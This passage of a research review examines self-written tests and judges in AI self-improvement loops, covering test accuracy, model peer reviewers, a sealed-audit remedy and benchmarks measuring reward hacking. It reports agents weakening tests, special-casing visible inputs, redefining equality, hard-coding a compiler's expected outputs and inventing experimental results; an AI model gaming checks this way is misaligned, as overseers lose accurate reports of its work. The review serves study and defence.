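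On competition problems from LiveCodeBench, most first drafts were wrong, and a failed test more often meant that the program really was wrong. GPT-4o's share of problems solved rose from 46% to 49% after one round in which it learned only that its program had failed, with nearly all of the gain on medium-difficulty problems. That was the only clear improvement. The other three models did no better overall or got worse, and all four did worse when they saw the details of their failed tests than when they saw only the verdict.

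The base-rate effect also explains this pattern, because a larger share of test failures are false alarms when more of the programs are correct. Suppose a suite fails 40% of correct programs and 90% of wrong ones. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, it fails 36 correct programs and 9 wrong ones, so four in five failures are false alarms. If only 40 are correct, it fails 16 correct programs and 54 wrong ones, so fewer than one in four failures is a false alarm. A loop whose incumbent is already good resembles the first case, so it should require more evidence before accepting a new test that the incumbent fails.

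### Newer models

Models from 2024 wrote the tests in that study, and the best models now do better. On *QTestBench* (2026), a benchmark of tests for quantum programs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 for accepting correct code, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder scored 0.42 and 0.37 because their overly strict tests rejected much of the trusted code. The strong models were better at accepting correct programs than at rejecting faulty ones, the opposite of the verifiers in *Veritas*. Whether a test is more likely to accept faulty code or reject correct code seems to depend on the model and the task, and a designer without trusted examples cannot tell in advance.

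When models have to work out expected results from prose, the main fault in their tests is still that they are too strict. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the same models could decide whether a given program meets a specification and write a test suite that accepts programs that do. On the first task, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.90 on F1, which combines the share of programs judged correct that really are correct with the share of correct programs the model recognised. Their test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models added requirements that were not in the specification. Most of the models were open ones writing in a single pass without step-by-step reasoning, so a frontier agent would score higher. Reasoning narrowed the gap between the two abilities from 0.27 to 0.10 for a Claude Opus model, but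 did not narrow it for GPT-5.1.

The researchers then corrected each wrong expected value by running a reference program, and the repaired suites still caught 94% of wrong solutions. So the models were good at choosing inputs that expose errors but bad at computing the expected outputs, much as GPT-4o had been in 2025. Discarding any suite that rejected one program known to be correct took less work. It cut the false rejection rate from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites survived. Both methods need a trusted program, which a loop without an external verifier may not have.

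Reviewing a test suite by eye is a poor substitute, because this kind of error is hard to see. When the researchers planted mistakes in model-written lists of acceptable answers, models noticed a wrongly included answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. A missing answer is harder to notice because nothing in the list marks where it should be.

Models do better at ordinary unit tests, the kind developers write for small pieces of existing code. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) covers 14,320 such tests written by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4. Only 623 of them, about 4%, ran and then failed because the expected value disagreed with the code. This count leaves out tests that repeat a bug in the code, because those tests pass.

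Some comparisons also favour models over people. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests from models that had retrieved relevant parts of the project caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison was uneven, though. The existing tests were general-purpose, and a bug that reaches a project's history has usually already got past most of the project's tests. The models wrote tests for the point when a developer fixes a particular bug, which is when there is most for a new test to catch.

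In a self-improvement loop, a self-written test often catches gross failures reasonably well but is poor at measuring small differences in quality. These tests are also often too strict, which gives the agent a legitimate reason to loosen them.

### Model reviewers beside scientists

The trusted verdict on a research paper has to come from people, and people disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, that corresponds to a kappa of about one third. A model reviewer whose kappa with one committee is only about one third may therefore be doing as well as a second committee would.

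Because verdicts are so noisy, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) looked at individual criticisms in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists rated whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it.

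The top-rated human reviewer of each paper was correct more often than any model, at 92% against 86% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but more of the models' correct criticisms were important. Among GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% met all three standards, compared with 48% for the top-rated human. The other two models showed no statistically significant difference from that human on this measure. All three models did better than the lowest-rated human reviewer.

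Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28 because they called most criticisms correct and would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. On significance, they agreed 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. This low agreement beyond chance limits how finely anyone can grade a reviewer, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison between models and humans, since the same raters judged both.

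Two findings matter more for a loop than the averages. First, the models repeated one another more than humans did. About 21% of pairs of criticisms from two different models made the same point about the same part of a paper, against about 3% for two humans. Second, the three models together raised only 46% of the criticisms that the human reviewers raised, although they commented on most of the same passages. A paper revised until none of the three models had further criticisms could still leave more than half of the human reviewers' criticisms unaddressed.

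The models also made mistakes that a writer who followed their reviews would act on. The scientists' most common complaint was that a model did not know the norms of a paper's field. For example, one model faulted a particle-physics paper for withholding material that the collaboration customarily keeps internal. Another common complaint was that a model reported something as missing when the paper included it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models, though the paper contained an equation and several lines on the correction. An agent revising that paper to satisfy its reviewer would add the correction a second time, which might well raise the score.

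Later models strike a different balance between the quality of their criticisms and the share of valid points they find, but they are not clearly better overall. On a benchmark that the same team built from the study, 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms met all three standards, but it raised only 27% of the valid points that humans had made. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of those points, and 71% of its criticisms met all three standards, which is no better overall than Opus 4.5. Models did the grading, after the team found that model graders agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other.

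*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in real use, at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26, where each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled model review alongside the human ones. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the model reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was 0.67 points, on a scale from −2 to 2, for finding technical errors. Participants also found the model reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. They chose to take part and knew which review came from a model, so the survey measures satisfaction better than accuracy.

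Their most common written criticism was that the model reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. That is a serious weakness for a selection score, because an overall mark for a paper rests largely on those qualities. The organisers also tested the review system by having a model insert 783 flaws into published papers. The system mentioned 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance, which is consistent with the criticism. A self-improvement loop also needs the score to drop when a flaw appears. The pilot didn't test this, because the organisers deliberately left scores out of the reviews.

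### Higher scores for model-written papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model reviewer, running on DeepSeek-R1, that imitated a committee with three reviewers, a rebuttal and an area chair's summary. The system accepted papers that averaged 6 out of 10 or more. In a first test on 100 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, half of them accepted and half rejected, it matched the real decision 73.7% of the time, a kappa of about 0.47. That is higher than the kappa of roughly one third for two NeurIPS committees, but the test was easier because it had no borderline papers. The rejected papers all had human scores of 4 or below, and the accepted ones 6 or above.

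In the next experiment, a research agent wrote a paper from the keywords of each of 100 human-written ICLR submissions. The reviewer gave the model-written papers an average score of 6.21 and the human ones 5.94. In head-to-head comparisons, the model-written paper won 66% of the time and the human one 26%, with the rest tied. The reviewer accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones. In a smaller check on three topics, reviewers built on models from other companies also gave the model-written papers higher average scores.

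The reviewer would be right to score the agent's papers higher if they were better, but Li and colleagues argue that they were not. Their strongest evidence is that the research agent ran no experiments. To save time and cost, it predicted the results and wrote them up. The reviewer therefore preferred papers with invented results to papers by people who had presumably done the work. A reviewer that sees only the text has little chance of detecting this, so the failure reflects the limited evidence it was given as much as the reviewer itself.

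Thirteen readers with graduate training in computer science, three of them co-authors of the study, also compared 15 pairs of papers, each with one human-written and one model-written paper, without knowing which was which. Two readers judged each pair, and they preferred the human paper in 17 judgements (57%) and the model-written one in 10 (33%). Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The pairs were the 15 in which the model-written paper had the largest lead in score, where the reviewer's errors were probably greatest. The result is therefore weak evidence about the average paper, but it is more informative about a loop, because a loop also keeps the papers that its judge overrates most.

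Style accounts for some of the gap. When the researchers had a model reword 40% of the text in human papers while keeping the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the acceptance mark. Human papers on subjects such as bias, risk and the limits of a method tended to score lower, and about 5% of the human papers stayed below the mark after five rounds of revision. Some of the gains from revision were substantive. For the model-written papers, two of the researchers checked 174 complaints that rewriting could fix and agreed that the revised paper had improved on 81.

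Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own writing, which would suggest using a different model as the judge. The results in *LLM-REVal* fit a broader bias towards model-written prose in general, which switching to another model as judge does not remove. If that bias added a fixed amount to every score, it would cancel out when a loop compares two model-written versions, but the rewording experiment suggests that it grows as the prose becomes more like a model's.

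## Experiments in which an agent edits a program and its tests together

When an agent maintains both a program and the tests that grade it, what the score measures can change during the loop. Guo and colleagues designed their Atari experiment to study this by comparing the agent's self-scores with a hidden measure of how well its program plays.

### High self-scores and poor play

Each run began with a weak program and a first set of tests. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked on five games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. After ten rounds, the final program played 30 complete games, six on each of five random seeds, under altered rules that the agent could not observe. One alteration, called sticky actions, makes the game sometimes repeat the previous move whatever the program chooses, which hurts programs that depend on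 exact timing. The average score over the 30 games counted as the program's true performance.

The first experiment had no check to stop bad edits from taking effect. All 35 model-game pairs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the final programs scored below random play, and none matched the human reference score for its game. The self-scores also did not separate stronger programs from weaker ones. Three models gave 1.00 to their Breakout programs, which scored 19.1, 7.4 and 5.4 in the hidden games, where random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5.

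The count of 15 sounds a little worse than it is. Six of those programs lost at Pong by 21 points to nil, which is barely worse than random play, which loses by 20.7 on average. Most of the other nine are clearer failures. For example, Qwen3.6-Plus wrote programs that scored zero in Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, with self-scores between 0.92 and 0.96.

A self-score of 1.00 is usually just the pass rate on tests the agent chose, so an agent that reports it is not claiming that the program plays well. A perfect score is a problem for the loop because it cannot rise when the program improves and, if the tests are easy, does not fall when the program gets worse.

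Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways a run can fail. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a useful program, although its tests already pass. In a failure to keep, the agent finds a useful program but loses it in later edits, and changes the tests to fit the new version. One unprotected Breakout run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an example of the second. The program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%.

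The final score alone cannot show whether the agent wrote a good program and failed to keep it or never wrote one. This matters when choosing a remedy, because a better rule for accepting edits can protect a good program but does much less for an agent that has not written one.

### Remedies that rely on the agent's own tests

The researchers then tried several rules on Breakout, with three runs for each model and rule. The table averages the published results for the five models that finished under every rule. (Kimi-K2.5, a sixth, ran out of time under one of them.)

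| Rule | How it works | Average final score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Every edit takes effect | 9.8 | 5.6 to 19.1 |
| Strengthening only | The agent may make its tests stricter but not looser | 6.4 | 2.4 to 9.3 |
| Beat a baseline | The program must beat a trivial one on the agent's own check | 5.8 | 3.0 to 8.5 |
| Self-test gate with rollback | The agent's tests decide, and a rejection restores the last accepted program and tests | 9.6 | 6.8 to 13.4 |
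| Sealed audit | A hidden comparison with the incumbent decides, and a rejection restores it | 21.6 | 13.5 to 35.1 |
| Sealed audit, scores disclosed | The same, but the agent also sees the audit's scores | 15.0 | 8.3 to 28.0 |

The strengthening-only rule prevents the agent from openly weakening tests, but the agent can keep adding strict tests of the wrong thing, such as how the paddle moves when the ball arrives from one convenient angle. The rule may also do harm, because the agent cannot remove a wrong test once it has been added, and later programs have to satisfy it. Four of the six models did worse under this rule than with no protection, although the runs varied so much that chance could explain some of the difference.

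Requiring a candidate to beat a trivial baseline is too weak a test, because almost any working program passes, including one that has just lost half of its earlier score. Neither of these rules compares the candidate with the incumbent, which is necessary to detect the loss of earlier gains.

The self-test gate with rollback protects the incumbent, but it still bases its decisions on tests that can share the candidate's mistakes. In this comparison, it did not change the average.

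### How the sealed audit decides

The researchers call their own remedy the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent keeps writing tests and can use them for debugging, but they no longer decide what the loop keeps. One round goes as follows:

1. The harness, which is the fixed software that runs the loop, checks that the candidate is valid. If it is not, the harness keeps the incumbent and returns "reject".
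2. The candidate's own tests produce a self-score, which the harness records for the researchers and otherwise ignores.
3. The audit has the incumbent and the candidate play the same hidden game instances several times each. The averages are *b* for the incumbent and *c* for the candidate.
4. The harness accepts the candidate if *c* ≥ *b* − δ, where δ = max(δ_min, ρ|*b*|).
5. On acceptance, the candidate's program and tests both become the incumbent. On rejection, the harness restores both old versions. Either way, the agent learns only the verdict.

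The term δ allows for noise, because a program's average score over a few games varies by luck. It is a fixed share ρ of the incumbent's score, but never less than δ_min. If ρ is 10% and δ_min is 1 point, an incumbent that scores 14.2 has an allowance of 1.42, and the harness accepts any candidate that scores at least 12.78.

The rule therefore blocks clear losses without requiring a gain, but small losses can accumulate because it compares each candidate only with the incumbent. Ten consecutive acceptances, each at the limit of a 10% allowance, would leave a program with 35% of its original score. The Breakout runs showed no such drift, but a longer run might. A second comparison, with the best version so far, would prevent it.

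All six models finished higher with the sealed audit than with no protection. Gemini 3 Flash scored 30.0 with the audit, about the human reference score, and 7.9 without it. In three other games, with four models each, the audit raised the final score in nine of twelve comparisons, made no difference in two and lowered one slightly. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs lost every point with or without the audit, so the audit had no better program to keep.

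Disclosing the audit's scores to the agent undid part of the gain. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7, but the size of that drop is uncertain because the model's three runs under the sealed audit spanned 52 points. There is better evidence that disclosure lowers scores than for how much it lowers them. Five models did worse with disclosure, and the sixth model's score did not change. If disclosure made no difference, all five changes would go in the same direction about 6% of the time.

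### How much of the gain is rollback

Unlike an unprotected loop, the sealed audit brings in outside evidence and restores the old version after a rejection. It may also have given the agents more attempts, because the first Breakout comparison did not hold the number of proposals equal. So Guo and colleagues ran a smaller pilot with four models and the same number of proposals under each rule.

The unprotected programs finished at 7.7 points on average, those under the self-test gate with rollback at 13.9, and those under the sealed audit at 15.4. Rollback using only the agent's own tests therefore provided 6.2 of the 7.7 points that the audit gained over no protection. Nearly all of the benefit came from keeping good programs. The best programs during the runs were about equally good under all three rules, but the unprotected runs lost 6.9 points between their peak and their finish, while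 runs under the other two rules lost half a point or less.

For the same four models, the self-test gate averaged 10.1 in the first comparison and 13.9 in the pilot, and the audit's advantage over it shrank from 8 points to 1.5. Such differences are unsurprising with so few runs and such wide ranges. The audit probably helps, but the study doesn't establish how much.

The gate probably works despite such poor tests because they still catch candidates that break outright, and rejecting one of them can save a run. The gate rejected four candidates on average, against nearly seven for the audit. But rollback happens only when a candidate is rejected. In the pilot, MiniMax-M2.7's tests rejected none of its candidates, and its programs finished at 1.6, against 1.3 with no protection. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) proposes that platforms refuse to run such loops unattended unless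 the old version is kept and someone has measured how strong the verifier is.

The audit also made mistakes. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted a second program because the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, although true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores lay between 5.7 and 8.0. The run therefore stayed at 13.8, slightly above the 12.2 at which the unprotected run ended. A sealed audit is a small hidden test, so its scores are subject to sampling error.

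The altered rules raise a more basic doubt about the study, because the agent isn't told about them. It could test its program carefully under the ordinary rules, deserve its perfect score there, and still fail in games where the console repeats moves at random. The gap between self-score and true performance therefore reflects both poor testing and missing information, and the main results do not separate the two. Withholding the rules is reasonable as a model of practice, where conditions often differ from those the developer imagined, but it puts self-written tests at a disadvantage.

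### A separate tester and a hidden verdict

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, got much better results from model-written tests. Their loop produces skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference notes that help an agent with a particular task. One session of a language model writes a skill and applies it to the task. A second session of the same model writes the tests from the task description, the input data and the output. It has no access to the first session's reasoning or the skill.

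The tests stay fixed as long as the output fails any of them, and the first session repairs the skill using the second session's diagnosis. Once the output passes them all, the system runs the skill in a fresh environment against the benchmark's hidden tests and reports only whether it succeeded. If it failed, the tester writes harder tests and the cycle continues, for at most five hidden checks. The loop keeps the version that does best on the hidden tests.

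On 85 tasks from a benchmark called SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 71.1% of the time with these skills, 53.5% with skills written by people and 30.6% with no skill. Removing the separate tester but keeping the hidden verdicts lowered success to 41.1%, about the same as the 42.4% from giving the agent only the background documents. Each of these last two figures comes from a single run. In this setting, an accept-or-reject verdict alone gave the model too little information to make repairs, and the tests supplied the detail it needed.

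The reverse experiment, with tests but no hidden verdict, would be more useful for a loop without an external verifier. The closest comparison is a baseline in which one session drafted, tested and refined its own skills for at least three rounds. It reached 34.1%, barely above having no skill. That baseline also differs from the full system in other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of the hidden verdict. The same tests also appear to have been used to select each skill and then score it on the same task. The 71.1% therefore applies to tasks on which the loop had already received outside help, and would probably be lower on a task without hidden tests.

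One task shows why the verdict mattered. The agent had to find a planet's orbital period from a star's changing brightness, correct to five decimal places. In the third round, its answer passed all 15 model-written tests but failed one of the four hidden ones. The tester had allowed a 1% error in the period because it had no information about how exact the hidden test would be. Two rounds later, the tester made the opposite mistake, failing the agent's more accurate period of 3.24156 days because its own cruder method gave 3.24158.

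Between those two rounds, after a second hidden failure, the agent stopped adjusting its method and replaced it with a better one, which passed everything. The model-written tests had helped find bugs, including all those in the first attempt, which passed none of the 15. But they could not show that the whole method was too coarse.

### Learning to test from known answers

In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the outside evidence during training instead. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning to write a program, write test cases for it, run them, and revise the program based on the results. The training problems came with correct solutions and trusted tests. The model earned one reward for programs that passed more of the trusted tests, and another for the share of its own test cases that the correct solution passed. During training, it saw results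 only for test cases that the correct solution passed.

After training, the model had none of this help and had to assume that its tests were right. The share of valid test cases had risen from about half to nearly 90% during training. On competition problems from LiveCodeBench, the model solved 36.9% at the first attempt, 39.5% after three turns and 42.4% after 19, although it had trained with at most three turns. The version that Jin and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, also called *ReVeal*, reports gains over more than 20 turns.

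In the *ReVeal* experiment, revision corrected 10.6% of the programs that were initially wrong and broke only 0.2% of those that were right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, solved fewer easy problems after repairing its code against its own tests. Part of the difference is the base-rate effect, because most first attempts in *ReVeal* were wrong and revision had fewer programs to break than to fix. The rest presumably comes from the training, which gave the model feedback thousands of times on whether its tests were valid.

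Jin and colleagues also took steps against reward hacking, because a model rewarded whenever its own tests pass can write trivial code and trivial tests. They judged each program by the trusted tests alone, and counted the reward for valid test cases only towards the turn in which the model wrote them. In a comparison on another base model, training without a testing loop reached 33.9%, training with the loop but rewarding only the final result reached 37.5%, and adding rewards for each turn brought it to 38.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from practice at testing and revising with a trustworthy score at the end, and the separate reward for testing added little.

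Competition problems suit this method because they state the required inputs and outputs exactly and usually include examples. Guo and colleagues' agents had no comparable specifications or examples. It is an open question whether a model that learned to test this way would test well on a loosely described task.

### Tests in software repair

Repairing bugs in real projects lies between the two. A bug report is informal, but the project already exists and usually has its own tests. The standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 reported issues from Python projects and scores each repair with hidden tests based on the developers' fix.

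Writing extra tests made little difference to how many issues agents solved in Chen, Peng and colleagues' *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026). GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because this compares different models, the researchers also varied the instructions given to each model. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write tests, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to. The number of issues solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 both times, with 27 issues gained and 27 lost. Kimi solved 13 fewer without new test files, but used half as many input tokens.

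The intervals are wide enough that Kimi could have had a real loss of up to about six percentage points. The finding also concerns tests used as a working aid, not tests used to accept or reject anything. Most of what the agents wrote in them was code to print values, and an agent that wrote no test file could still run the project's existing tests. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) made heavier use of model-written tests that reproduce the bug, using the results of running them in its diagnosis. It solved 59.4% of issues on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compared with 50.5% for the plain agent that Chen, Peng and colleagues used. On SWE-bench Verified, its lead was only 2 points.

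A model-written test is better evidence for accepting a repair if it first fails on the old code. The agent did not choose the old code, and a test that passes on it cannot have detected the bug. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, tried this on 120 bugs at Google. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the repair and the test together, with 20 attempts per bug. The developers' hidden test passed on 18% of all attempts, and on 44% of those whose own test failed before the repair and passed after it. Asking for a test did not reduce the number of bugs the agent could fix.

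The test more than doubled the chance that a repair was right, but a loop that relied on it would still have accepted more wrong repairs than right ones. The researchers found that common causes of failure included repairs that fitted the agent's own test too closely and tests that fitted the repair.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured what happens when a model keeps revising a repair or its test until the repair passes. They started with repairs and tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written separately for 449 issues. In 229 cases the repair passed the generated test, and 179 of those repairs (78%) also passed the hidden tests. For the other 220, the model could change either the repair or the test in a loop of up to 15 rounds. After the loop, 22 more repairs passed their generated tests, but only 8 of them (36%) passed the hidden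 tests. One of the 8 had been correct before the loop, and the loop broke two other correct repairs, so the net gain was five correct repairs across the 220 issues.

A pass after the loop was much less likely to mean a correct repair than a pass before it. The issues that reached the loop were presumably harder, which lowers the share of correct repairs, and the loop stops as soon as the repair passes the test, even if the repair is wrong. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a pass after an edit to the test can reflect either a better specification or a weaker requirement, and that telling which requires tracking what changed. Weakened tests were not the main problem here, though, because the model had changed only the repair in 18 of the 22 cases. Hiding the test from the model did not help either, since 13 of the 18 repairs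 that went on to pass it still failed the hidden tests.

### Fixing the tests before the edit

Some loops start from software that already works, and the main risk is that an edit will break it. The old version can then supply the expected test results. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2026) applied this to an agent that rewrites the harness it runs in. Its system, TeSearch, has a language model write many test suites for the old code and searches for a small suite that catches as many planted faults as possible. It then keeps that suite unchanged and rejects any edit that fails a test.

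The researchers tried the gate on 470 edits to eight parts of one agent's harness. GPT-5.4 had written the edits for ordinary goals such as speed, and two people checked whether each one kept the old behaviour. The project's own tests rejected 25% of the 217 edits that changed behaviour. TeSearch's suites rejected 60% of them, but also rejected 10 of the 253 harmless edits. The total variation bound sets a minimum for the sum of two error rates, the share of behaviour-changing edits accepted and the share of harmless edits rejected. That sum was 0.75 with the project's tests and 0.44 with TeSearch's suites. Each decision took 3.5 seconds and needed no model call.

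A language model wrote these tests, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment, but here it had working code to copy the expected results from, and the agent could not revise the tests along with its edit. The drawback is that the gate rejects every change in behaviour. That was correct in this experiment, because each behaviour-changing edit was a deliberate example of a harmless edit gone wrong. But a gate of this kind would also reject an improved Breakout program that starts returning balls it used to miss.

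## Visible tests against hidden tests: measured test weakening and special-casing

A fixed test suite, like TeSearch's, keeps an agent from rewriting its tests, but an agent that can read the suite may still write a program that does little beyond passing it. Several groups have measured how often this happens, mostly by giving an agent a task description and a visible test suite, letting it work until it passes or runs out of time, and then running a hidden suite on the result. The agent doesn't write the visible tests, so unlike self-written tests, they don't inherit its misreading of the task.

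Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap:

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points, but the gap alone does not identify its cause. The agent may have deliberately special-cased the visible inputs. It may have overfitted unintentionally by fixing one failed test after another without building the general solution. Or the hidden tests may just be harder, so that even a program with neither fault would score lower on them.

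Special-casing can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate fix, even for someone who reads the code. The Qwen Team describes an agent repairing Carbon, a date-handling library. The agent noticed that the visible tests set the default conversion factors and still expected calendar arithmetic, so it added a condition for exactly that configuration. *The Verification Horizon* lists this as overfitting to visible tests. The condition could also be a fair reading of what the library's maintainers wanted, since such rules are often written down only in tests.

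### Features that work singly and fail together

In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, the agent builds a whole program from a written specification. The reference programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests, 59 per task on average, check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests, 93 on average, combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features this way, and the reference program passes both suites.

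Zhao and colleagues ran each of three coding agents inside three kinds of outer loop. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. The first loop refines a single version and returns its final state. The second, based on Karpathy's Autoresearch, keeps the version with the best visible score. The third, AIDE, grows a tree of versions and extends the one that scores best.

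Visible scores were close to 100% almost everywhere, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points below its visible ones under all three loops. Codex had its largest gap under the loop that kept the best visible score, while OpenCode had its largest gap under AIDE, so no loop was reliably safer. The gap also grew with program size. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000.

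Because nearly every visible score was at the ceiling, the gap is almost equal to the share of hidden tests that a program failed. The finding that gaps grow with program size and shrink with model capability is therefore close to a finding that large programs are hard to get right and that better models get more of them right. This still matters to anyone who runs a loop on the visible score, because the visible score doesn't show the difference. But "reward hacking" is a strong name for the gap, because Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they read samples of the programs. Most failures came from features that worked alone but broke in combination, or from missed edge cases. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because it handled each kind of query in separate code that did not share information about the tables.

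The rare exploits can do disproportionate damage in a loop, because the loop can select an exploit over a better candidate. On the task of building a C compiler, Codex first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table of the expected results for the visible test programs and looked up each answer instead of compiling anything. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it over the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

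One remedy is to make the visible tests more like the hidden ones, which Zhao and colleagues tried by adding visible tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly moved on several other tasks. Better tests seem to help an agent that lacked only feedback much more than one that can't yet do the work.

### What happens over more steps

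*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied optimisation tasks, where a loop can keep improving a score almost without end. Agents built on three leading models tuned programs for graphics processors (the KernelBench benchmark) and algorithms for hard optimisation problems (ALE-Bench). The agents saw their scores on a public set of cases, and the researchers measured the results on a separate set. The public score rose without any real gain in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. The share of such optimisations grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

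That rise can happen without cheating. In a longer run, there are more lucky scores for selection to keep, and more changes accumulate that improve results on the public cases but not on others. Repeating the measurements would reveal the luck, but only new cases would reveal the overfitting.

The researchers also tried self-criticism, which, like self-written tests, has the agent judge its own work. They asked for it either at random or after a sudden jump in the public score. It cut the share of empty gains on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some settings. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently reduce the share, and in some settings the share went up.

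### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts violations without judging intent. It takes tasks from the coding benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and uses a model to alter the visible tests so that they conflict with the task description. In one version, a single expected result is wrong. For example, the test for a range function might expect "3-6" to give `[3, 4, 5, 7]`. In the other, the suite requires two different results for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report a flawed test. An agent that follows them scores zero, so any pass is a violation.

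GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible software repairs that had one wrong expected result, and 2.9% of the contest problems altered in the same way. The stronger models of 2025 generally cheated more on the repairs, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easier, perhaps because an agent needs to understand the code before it can cheat.

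The agents used four methods: they weakened the tests, mostly by changing an expected result; special-cased the tested inputs; redefined equality so that any comparison would succeed; and had the program track earlier calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their violations, while OpenAI's models spread their violations across all four methods.

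Locking the test files therefore stops some models far better than others. Making tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but did not block the other methods. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but worsened results on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects on simple tasks. GPT-5 violated the description on 92% of the contest problems with contradictory tests when given a looser prompt, and on 1% when given the strictest. On the software repairs, the same kind of change lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end the task by flagging it for a person worked better there, lowering the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate hardly changed.

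Letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the average pass rate on the ordinary repairs from 80% to 83%, and the violation rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. A self-improvement loop consists of repeated submission with feedback, so it should produce some of both effects.

These rates measure disobedience under pressure to pass, so they are weaker evidence of how often an agent that writes its own tests weakens one that should have stayed as it was. Many model-written suites contain at least one wrong expected result, so such an agent will often face a test that no correct program can pass. But nobody has forbidden it to edit the test, and editing may be the right thing to do. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) raises this objection to ImpossibleBench, noting that many of the violations the benchmark counts, especially by models from companies other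 than OpenAI, consist of correcting a wrong test. That breaks an explicit rule, but without the rule it would arguably be good practice.

### Accepted cheats as examples

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used tasks of this kind in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study agents that can see one another's work. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass.

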